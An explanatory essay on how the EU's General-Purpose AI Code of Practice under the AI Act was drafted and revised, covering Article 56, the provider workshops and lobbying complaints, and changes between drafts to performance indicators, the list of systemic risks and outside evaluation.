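# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: how it was drafted and how it can be revised

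## What the Code is and why the AI Act left the details to it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that AI developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to general-purpose AI models in general, while the Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the chapter) applies only to the most advanced ones. The chapter contains ten general undertakings, called Commitments, each with specific steps, called Measures. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Code as key to carrying out the Act and the centre of heated discussions.

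The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules depend on what an AI system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and attaches heavier duties to others, such as software that sorts job applications, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out. The model underneath a chatbot fits this scheme badly because the same model may draft letters, write code and sort job applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how lawmakers added a separate set of rules for such models late in the negotiations.

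Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A model's provider is responsible for it. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, for payment or free of charge, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Article 2 covers providers outside the Union on the same terms. A company that builds its own model into a product it sells has also placed the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

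Article 53 requires all providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. A second, stricter tier of duties applies to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to what others build on it.

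Article 51 adds a numerical threshold to that definition. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). Taylor Wessing notes that a provider may submit reasons why a model above this threshold carries no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models that do carry systemic risk.

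### Four duties in a few general words

Article 55(1) adds four duties for this stricter tier. Providers must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or do harm). They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

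The article contains little else. It does not specify which risks a company should test for, how much testing is enough, who should do it, or what level of risk is acceptable. The chapter provides such details. For example, it includes the Model Report, in which a company justifies a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The most likely reason lawmakers left the details out of the Act is speed. The Act took more than three years to go from its first proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force, whereas a duty to use methods "reflecting the state of the art" requires something different whenever the methods change. Recital 116, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, therefore calls for codes of practice that reflect the state of the art and a diverse set of perspectives. The EU usually sets out technical detail in harmonised standards,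 which take time to develop. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were meant to rely on such standards. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment of the Act, postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. The duties on general-purpose models, which had a code of practice to support them, kept their original dates.

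### Article 56, paragraph by paragraph

The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It did not change Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, and it replaced only the sixth of the nine paragraphs in Article 56, which covers codes of practice.

Paragraph 1 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes at Union level, taking international approaches into account. Under paragraph 2, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the type and nature of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them. Those procedures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability.

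Paragraph 3 sets out who takes part. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models, and the relevant national authorities, to participate in the drafting. Civil society organisations, academia, downstream companies and independent experts "may support the process". This wording places the regulated companies among the participants and most of their critics among the supporters, although the AI Office in the end gave the drafting itself to independent experts.

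Paragraphs 4 and 5 come closest to a mechanism for learning. Codes should state specific objectives and contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators where appropriate. Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the outcomes, measured against any such indicators. Indicators and reporting may be lighter for smaller companies. But the AI Office only has to "aim to ensure" that participants report, and a company takes on the duty to report under the Code only by signing it.

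Under paragraph 6, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, monitor whether participants achieve a code's objectives. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes the result. Under the earlier text of Article 56, the AI Office and the Board made this assessment together, so on paper the Board has moved from joint assessor to adviser. The earlier text also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a legally binding executive measure. The Omnibus removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not strictly need such approval.

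Paragraph 7 allows the AI Office to invite all providers to adhere to a code, though those without systemic-risk models may limit their adherence to the duties of Article 53. Paragraph 8 requires the AI Office, "as appropriate", to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly in light of emerging standards. The Commission has since said that it will review the Code at least every two years. Paragraph 9 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the drafters missed by nearly ten weeks.

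The rest of paragraph 9 allows the Commission to set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55, by implementing act, if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The Omnibus left this power in place. The power gave companies a reason to cooperate in the drafting, because a failed code could have led to binding rules on the same subjects with less of their own wording in them.

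### What a signature is worth

Article 55(2) allows providers of models with systemic risk to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. In this sense the Code is interim. A harmonised standard carries more legal weight. Article 55(2) gives a provider that complies with one "the presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start from the assumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers.

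Signing the Code is also a way of showing compliance, but it brings no such presumption. Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that carries out every Measure has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission may still find a breach of Article 55.

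Signing the Code does change how the European Commission supervises a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Other providers must show compliance by other adequate means and explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still end up measuring itself against the Code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can opt out of a chapter, losing its benefits, and can withdraw from the Code entirely at any time.

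The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs, and three dates govern them:

- On 2 August 2025 the duties began to apply.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines.
- By 2 August 2027 providers must bring into line any model that was already on the market before August 2025.

The Omnibus did not change these dates, so signatories had duties in the first year but faced no fines. The AI Office also promised leniency, saying it would regard signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

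### Learning from practice, or recording it

A law that states general duties and leaves the detail to a revisable text, with regular reports from the companies that apply it, resembles a type of rule-making that the political economists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin have studied for years. They call it experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements, which work as steps in a cycle:

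1. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set broad goals and provisional ways of measuring progress towards them.
2. The local bodies have wide discretion to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return they report regularly and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of others who chose different means to the same ends.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in response to that review.

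The abstract of *Experimentalist governance* (2012), their later handbook chapter, stresses that the frameworks are "deliberately provisional". In *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, their earlier paper on the EU, the goals include full employment and social inclusion. The 2011 paper extends the idea to private bodies. One of its cases is forestry, where retailers, public purchasers and industry associations compared the certificates of the Forest Stewardship Council with those of its business-led rivals. This led the rivals to raise their standards and the Council to make certification cheaper and more practical, though the two sides remained some way apart.

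Sabel and Zeitlin expect such arrangements where nobody can define a good solution in advance and no single actor can impose one. The first condition fits the testing of advanced AI models fairly well. The second is more doubtful because the EU can impose rules on its own market, although it depends on the companies for much of the knowledge needed to write them.

Article 56 matches their four steps only in part. It provides for objectives and indicators, and the Act leaves providers free to choose other adequate means. It meets the third step only partly, because companies report to the AI Office but no paragraph calls for comparing one company's results with another's. Paragraph 8 ties revision to emerging standards "in particular" and does not mention the contents of the reports. Whether the Code works as an experimentalist arrangement therefore depends on how the AI Office and the signatories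 use it.

Conversely, companies that help write a rule, and may decline to sign it, have reason to steer it towards what they already do. Drafters without their own laboratories may take their idea of a sound method from the companies' published policies. The text would then record industry practice, and later versions would follow that practice even if it got worse. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. They argue that broad discretion for providers and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on such systems. Their argument is about incentives and institutions, and they do not show how far the Code's text has in fact followed the companies.

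Recording existing practice and learning from experience can look alike from outside, because both produce reports, meetings and new versions. The natural first step in telling them apart is to compare the chapter with what companies did before July 2025. Measures that every large developer had already adopted suggest recording. Measures that none had adopted show that the drafters went beyond existing practice, but not that they learned from experience, since they may have relied only on their own judgement. The most common case is probably a mix, in which a Measure takes one careful company's practice and makes it a commitment for all signatories. Such a Measure records what that company already did but adds a new requirement for the others.

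Better evidence of learning would be a traceable link from a company's report to a new requirement. A company reports a result, such as a test that failed to detect a danger or an incident that its safeguards failed to prevent. The AI Office or other signatories compare it with results elsewhere. A later version of the Code, or official guidance on how to read it, then adds a requirement and cites the report as a reason. Timing alone would prove little, since companies also change their practice in response to competitors, other laws and accidents. A hard test would come when several companies drop a safeguard at once. If the requirement is then removed without evidence that the safeguard was useless, the Code is only recording what companies do. If the requirement stays, the Code has some force independent of company practice.

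The public cannot see much of this chain. Article 55(3) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to the information that authorities obtain under the article, including trade secrets. Outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish, changes in the Code's wording, and whatever reasons the AI Office gives for those changes.

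## Who wrote the first two drafts, and who was heard (September 2024 to February 2025)

The Chairs, the independent experts who wrote the Code, published each draft and added boxes to the second explaining their main changes. So an outsider can often trace a change in the wording to an objection, although the Chairs rarely named the organisation that raised it.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. It also ran a public consultation, which closed in September with 427 submissions. On 30 September it opened the drafting with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The participants included model providers, companies that build on the models, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics. The AI Office also invited observers from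 public bodies around the world that work on AI risk.

The plenary had four working groups. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. Group 2 worked on how to assess systemic risk, Group 3 on technical ways to reduce it, and Group 4 on companies' internal governance. The work of these last three groups became the Safety and Security chapter.

The AI Office chose the 13 Chairs and Vice-Chairs from experts who had expressed an interest. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024). Matthias Samwald chaired Group 2, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired Group 3, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Group 4. The independence rule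 in effect kept company employees from writing the text, so the Chairs had to learn about company practice in other ways.

In each round the Chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups, took written comments and rewrote it. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The groups met from 18 to 21 November, and participants could speak, ask the Chairs questions and answer polls. Written comments closed on 28 November with 354 submissions (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The Chairs also presented their work to the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament.

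The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for comments on the first. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the new draft. Group 4 discussed the governance rules with its Chairs on 16 January, a day after that deadline, so participants could not use the Chairs' answers in their written comments.

This pace limited what the Chairs could do with the comments. In the second draft, they wrote that they had focused on clarifications and missing details, and that they might not have reached the passages they left unchanged. So an unchanged Measure is weak evidence that the Chairs rejected the objections to it.

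### The first draft and its open questions

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) contained 22 Measures, 17 of them on systemic risk. The Chairs began with a list of six types of systemic risk that every signatory would have to address:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
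- the automated use of models for AI research and development
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Companies could add further risks, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy infringements. The Chairs also listed sources of risk: capabilities such as long-term planning, tendencies such as deception, and circumstances such as how easily a user could remove a model's guardrails.

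A signatory would then set out in its Framework, the company-wide document on systemic risk, how it would do the following:

1. Trace the pathways by which its model could cause each harm, and estimate their probability.
2. Sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, with at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards, and forecast when its models would show the warning signs.
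3. Test the model with "best-in-class" evaluations at regular points in training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and again at least every six months after release.
4. Match each tier with safety and security measures.
5. State the conditions under which it would stop developing a model or withdraw it.

The results for each model would go into a Safety and Security Report, which the Chairs later renamed the Model Report. Before release, the company would send the AI Office the same version of this report that it used for its own decision, and ensure "sufficient independent expert testing". It would also publish both the Framework and the reports, with redactions where necessary. The company itself would decide which risks were tolerable.

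The Chairs printed their open questions in boxes throughout the draft. They asked what the tiers of severity should be, and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They asked what would make an evaluation thorough enough and which cybersecurity standards should apply. They also asked how a developer could monitor a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone can then run a copy. Finally, they asked when outside testing before release was appropriate, and who could do it in an industry they called immature. Article 55 had left much the same matters open, so in November 2024 the drafters still had the hardest part of their work to do.

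The Chairs named the AI Act as their main source, followed by a review of existing best practices, the consultation and a workshop with providers. They also named three international texts: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed in 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024. The EU texts they cited included the Code of Practice on Disinformation, an earlier voluntary code for online platforms. They rarely tied a Measure to a specific source, so readers cannot tell from the list alone how much of the draft came from company practice.

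### The provider workshops and the dispute over access

The AI Office invited model providers, as "the main addressees of the Code", to dedicated workshops with the Chairs in each round, in addition to their seats in the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. That draft drew on the workshop and the consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

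On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published an investigation of how the code was drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* relies on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. The reported list of invitees to the provider workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also included European developers such as Mistral AI.

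About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said that emojis were the only way to react to a speaker. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot could pass before participants had received the document to be discussed. The Commission said that participants could give verbal feedback at meetings, but only those who had obtained a slot could do so.

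The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one. Its secretary general told Corporate Europe Observatory that she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the council called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

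Google made the opposite complaint in a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, with roughly thirty companies on the provider list and more than ten times as many other organisations. But developers could question the Chairs directly in small groups, while most other participants competed for ten question slots.

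The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, which describes workshops only for providers. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*) still accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

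There is nevertheless a good case for the workshops. In 2024 a handful of companies had the most advanced models and much of the practical knowledge of how to test them, including how long testing takes, how to bring out a model's full capabilities, and which safeguards hold up under attack. Without a laboratory, the chairs could hardly have answered their open questions from published papers alone. The second draft lists industry best practice and the "expertise and experience of providers" among its sources. Article 56 also gives providers a stronger role than civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society without having to and gave providers direct access in return.

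Academics, specialised testing firms and government AI safety institutes had tested advanced models too, so developers were not the only ones who knew how, and several kinds of outside expert took part in the plenary. Companies were well informed on some of the open questions, such as how burdensome publication would be, but they had an interest in the answer. Most importantly, the need for their knowledge is a reason to let companies explain their methods to the Chairs, but not to keep those explanations from everyone else. In December 2024 the Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops with all plenary participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. If so, academics and civil society groups had no chance to correct a company's claim about what was feasible.

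The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office, a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a business partner of several model providers, and the Centre's paying members included the largest technology companies. According to insiders, the consortium prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summaries could matter a good deal when the Chairs had three weeks for 354 submissions, but the investigation gives no example of a slanted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups turned to the European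 Ombudsman in June 2025, and *GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) adds their claim that the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

### What the second draft changed

In the second draft, the Chairs reorganised the text into 21 Commitments, each with Measures and, in many cases, key performance indicators. Nineteen of the Commitments concerned systemic risk. The Chairs reduced the list of mandatory risks from six to five by merging automated AI research into a category they now called loss of human oversight. They also narrowed the persuasion and manipulation category to "large-scale, harmful manipulation".

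For the first time they explained how they had picked the risks. They looked for harms that could spread quickly, cascade or prove irreversible. They also applied practical tests, such as whether methods to assess the risk existed or could reasonably be developed. Another test was "established practice", meaning that some providers, scientists or others had already shown they could assess aspects of the risk. This test favours risks that companies already work on, though it also counts work by scientists and others.

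A second list contained risks that companies would only have to consider, including threats to privacy and other fundamental rights. The first draft had already left such risks to the companies, which "may" identify them, although Corporate Europe Observatory describes the split as new in the second draft and as an opening for lobbyists. The second draft was firmer where it said that signatories "commit to considering" these risks, but in a softer passage the Chairs merely invited companies to draw on the list. The split mattered more in the third draft, when the Chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list after Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording.

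#### Duties that the Chairs eased

The provision on outside testing before release changed the most between the two drafts. The first draft had called for such testing in general terms. The second required a company to use outside assessors only for risks where it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. Providers had argued that outside testing was too new a field for a strict mandate, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a requirement for approval before release. Other stakeholders had continued to demand mandatory testing. The Chairs presented the new conditions as a response to both sides.

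They made three further changes to the reports:

- **Timing.** A company would now send the Model Report to the AI Office by the day of release, instead of before it. Providers had feared that an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval.
- **Content.** The report no longer had to match the one used for the company's own decision, but had to give the reasoning behind the decision. Some respondents had warned that under the old rule legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it.
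- **Publication.** A company could publish a model card or system card, the document that developers typically release alongside a model, in place of the Model Report. Providers had called publication of the full report overly burdensome and said that it went beyond the Act.

The Chairs' explanation of the last change is partly misleading. They wrote that they had eased the duty by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft already allowed this in almost the same words. The change actually eased the duty by accepting a model card, which companies already published, as sufficient.

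The second draft weakened one duty without explanation. In the first draft, a separate Measure required companies to notify the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe a substantial systemic risk might materialise. The second kept only a general promise to report such risks "where appropriate".

Wherever the Chairs named providers as the source of an objection, they narrowed the duty or clarified it in the way the providers wanted. This fits the campaigners' account, but it does not prove that the workshops were decisive, because the boxes do not separate what companies said in the workshops from what they wrote in the survey, which was open to all participants. The objections were mostly about cost, legal exposure and unclear wording, so if the Chairs were learning from companies at this stage, they were learning mainly what companies would find hard to accept. In no box did the Chairs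 cite a test result or an incident as the reason for a change. The warning about legal departments came closest to evidence from practice, but it was a prediction.

#### Duties that the Chairs tightened

Some changes were stricter on the companies. In response to requests for more concrete security rules, the Chairs committed signatories to protect unreleased model weights in line with Security Level 3, a benchmark from the American research institute RAND. The Chairs described this as stopping highly motivated and well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders. Companies would now review their Frameworks every six months instead of once a year. After releasing a model, they would have to give outside researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to penalise good-faith testing that follows agreed rules. The Chairs said few respondents had objected to testing after release.

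The Chairs also proposed dozens of performance indicators with numerical targets, which they called preliminary. None of them survived into the final Code. These are among the more demanding ones:

| Indicator in the second draft | Target for larger companies |
|---|---|
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that count as state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that have been reproduced | 50% |
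| Engineering hours spent on bringing out a model's full abilities in tests for the highest risk tiers, relative to the largest non-safety project | 75% |
| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% |
| Time to give independent assessors access to a released model | 30 days |

Such figures would have allowed the AI Office to compare companies, which Article 56 does not itself require. But a company could reach 10% by relabelling some of its research, and the Chairs warned in their drafting principles that companies might circumvent badly specified indicators.

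The second draft also contained two standards for judging a company's methods. An evaluation was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of what a model can do. A Framework did well on one indicator if it was comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of other providers with similar risks. Both standards would push a company to catch up when its competitors improved. But if several companies weakened their Frameworks together, each would still compare well with the others, while the researchers' standard would not fall just because the companies had lowered their own.

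The Chairs added a principle that would let companies improve on the Code's methods. Under it, a provider that could show that a less burdensome method was at least as safe should get recognition, and others should be able to adopt that method. This is close to the experimentalist idea of comparing different means to the same end. The Chairs did not yet specify who would judge whether a provider had shown this, or how it would lead to a change in the rules, because they had left the section on reviewing and updating the Code for a later version.

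## From the third draft to the final text (March to July 2025)

The Chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July. Between the two versions, the safety and security part went from 16 Commitments to ten. For the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the Chairs drew on 336 written submissions about the second draft and again added notes on their changes. The final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has no such notes, so readers have to compare it with the third draft and guess at the reasons for the last changes.

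Most of the reduction came from regrouping. The Chairs moved the rules on assessing risk during development, reviewing the Framework and notifying the AI Office into the Commitments on the Framework and the Model Report. They moved the rules on outside evaluation before release into an appendix.

One Commitment, on protecting whistleblowers, lost its force. The March draft would have committed signatories to "not retaliating against any worker" who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The July text lists the same promise as one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies, but some participants had pointed out that it does not cover companies with fewer than 50 employees. The Chairs had written the March Commitment partly to close that gap.

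Four other provisions show more clearly how the text moved:

| Provision | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final chapter (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Dozens, which the Chairs called "preliminary" | "does not include KPIs" | None |
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four "selected types of systemic risk" | Four "specified systemic risks" and a compulsory search for others |
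| Outside evaluation before release | Only if the company could not show that its model added no risk, or lacked expertise | "for all systemic risks identified", with exceptions | By "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with exceptions |
| Security | RAND's Security Level 3 | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | A "Security Goal" that each company defines |

### Performance indicators

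Under Article 56 of the Act, codes should include key performance indicators (KPIs) where appropriate. The Chairs asked for comments on their proposed KPIs in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Three months later, they had removed all of them and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

The Chairs' main reason was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit a target without achieving its purpose. They gave this reason under six of the Measures on risk analysis. For the indicator on engineering hours, they instead said that it did not suit the size and structure of many companies, and that meeting it would not have been enough to show good work. Some participants had read the indicators in the part on internal responsibilities as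 compulsory, which the Chairs said they had never intended.

The notes do not name anyone who asked for the indicators to be removed. The worry about gaming may well have come from the Chairs, who had already raised it in the second draft. It is a good argument against a target such as the share of research hours spent on safety, but a weaker one against counting how many evaluations others have reproduced or how many days an outside assessor waits for access. The Chairs could have kept a few indicators of that second kind, and they did not explain why they kept none.

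The numbers were replaced mostly by explanations. Companies must describe in the Model Report how they ran each evaluation and what remains uncertain. The final version also requires them to attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can examine some of the raw material directly. But comparing companies becomes harder when each chooses its own measures and describes them in its own terms.

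The final text also requires less measurement than the third draft. The March draft would have required signatories to use "best efforts" to express the four selected risks in quantitative metrics. The July text allows a qualitative score such as "moderate", although the risk tiers a company sets must still be measurable. The Chairs also dropped a requirement that the evaluation results larger companies reported to the AI Office be good enough for a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal. The chapter now requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it defines through validity and reproducibility.

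The legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to expectations about results. This fairly describes the companies' new freedom, but without indicators the Code contains few agreed ways to tell whether a company has achieved those results. In this respect the text moved closer to existing practice, because large developers already explained their testing in prose in their system cards.

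By contrast, a change in the glossary made the text stricter. Many Measures require methods that are at least "state of the art". In the third draft, a method could qualify through "relevant industry consensus" or through guidance from the AI Office. Companies that agreed on a weak method could therefore have made it the standard, unless the AI Office listed it as insufficient. In the final chapter, the methods that providers accept as best count only as "best practice", and the state of the art "goes beyond best practice", so a company can no longer meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do. The definition does not specify who decides which methods are state of the art, so much depends on how the AI Office interprets it.

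### The place of fundamental rights

The first two drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. In March the Chairs cut this list to four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They put discrimination on a second list, headed "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression and threats to democratic processes. Signatories had to assess a risk on the second list only if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities and they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it.

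The Chairs wrote that they wanted to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models, and that other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. They did not mention the request from Google and Microsoft to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional.

Several groups objected to the change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft" and that the range of risks had narrowed. It also said that the Code drew largely on companies' existing practices and earlier international promises. In late March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that risks to fundamental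 rights and democracy were systemic risks under the Act, and that a code of practice could not narrow what the legislators had agreed.

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* had already noted that signatories only had to consider risks to fundamental rights, while the draft treated risks such as cyber offence more firmly. Companies also objected, and they did not all want the same list of risks. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that focusing on the Chairs' chosen categories would leave too few resources for systemic risks with better evidence behind them.

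Both sides could point to Article 3(65). It lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, which supports the members of Parliament. It also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which supports the Chairs, since older and weaker systems can discriminate too. But a more capable model may discriminate in new ways or at a much larger scale, for example by making decisions that people used to make. The definition therefore justifies asking whether discrimination is a systemic risk of a given model, rather than assuming that it never is.

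The final chapter comes close to that position. The compulsory list still has four entries, but Samwald and colleagues added a search that every signatory must carry out:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, working through five types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It has to draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and concentration of power.
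2. It analyses the nature and sources of these risks, such as whether they grow with the model's capabilities or how fast they could spread.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

The company must describe this process in its Model Report. The Chairs also added serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights to the list of model capabilities that can be a source of risk, and added a mention of democratic processes to the definition of harmful manipulation.

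This is an improvement on the third draft, in which the longer list was only something to consider "as appropriate". A company can still conclude at the third step that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities and go no further. The AI Office can question the company's search, but the search does not guarantee that anyone tests a model for discrimination. The final text still requires companies to assess fewer risks in full than the first draft did. The members of Parliament and the civil society groups got part of what they wanted, though the final text does not show whether their objections were the reason.

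### Evaluation by outsiders

The second draft had allowed companies to skip outside assessment in many cases. In March the Chairs made it the default again. From 2 November 2025, independent assessors would have to examine a model before release "for all systemic risks identified", unless an exception applied. Having enough in-house expertise would no longer exempt a company.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, otherwise critical of the draft, welcomed this because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies thought "serious issues remain" in the third draft, called the outside risk assessments "burdensome", and also complained about copyright and transparency. The think tank interface (2025), which wanted stringent outside assessment, called the question "fiercely contested".

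The Chairs responded to each complaint. Some participants had said there were too few capable assessors, so the Chairs gave companies until November to find one. Others worried about trade secrets, so the Chairs let a company refuse an assessor who would not protect confidential information, even if that left it without one. They also made clear that the AI Office did not have to act as an assessor before release. Participants on the other side had asked for details about access and time, so the Chairs lengthened the Measure and gave 20 working days as an example of how long testing might take.

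The July text keeps two ways out. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exception, a company must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, though the company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
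- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. A model that was already on the market when the Chairs published the chapter is exempt if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The third draft had set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 May 2025. The Chairs moved it to the publication date, which made models released in the intervening ten weeks eligible too.

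This exception is sensible because repeating a full outside evaluation for a smaller or slightly altered version of a tested model would use up the time of assessors, who are scarce. But the comparison only shows that the new model is no worse than the old one. If the old one was never properly tested, its unknown risks carry over to the new one. The Chairs raised a similar concern in March, warning that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asking for critical comments.

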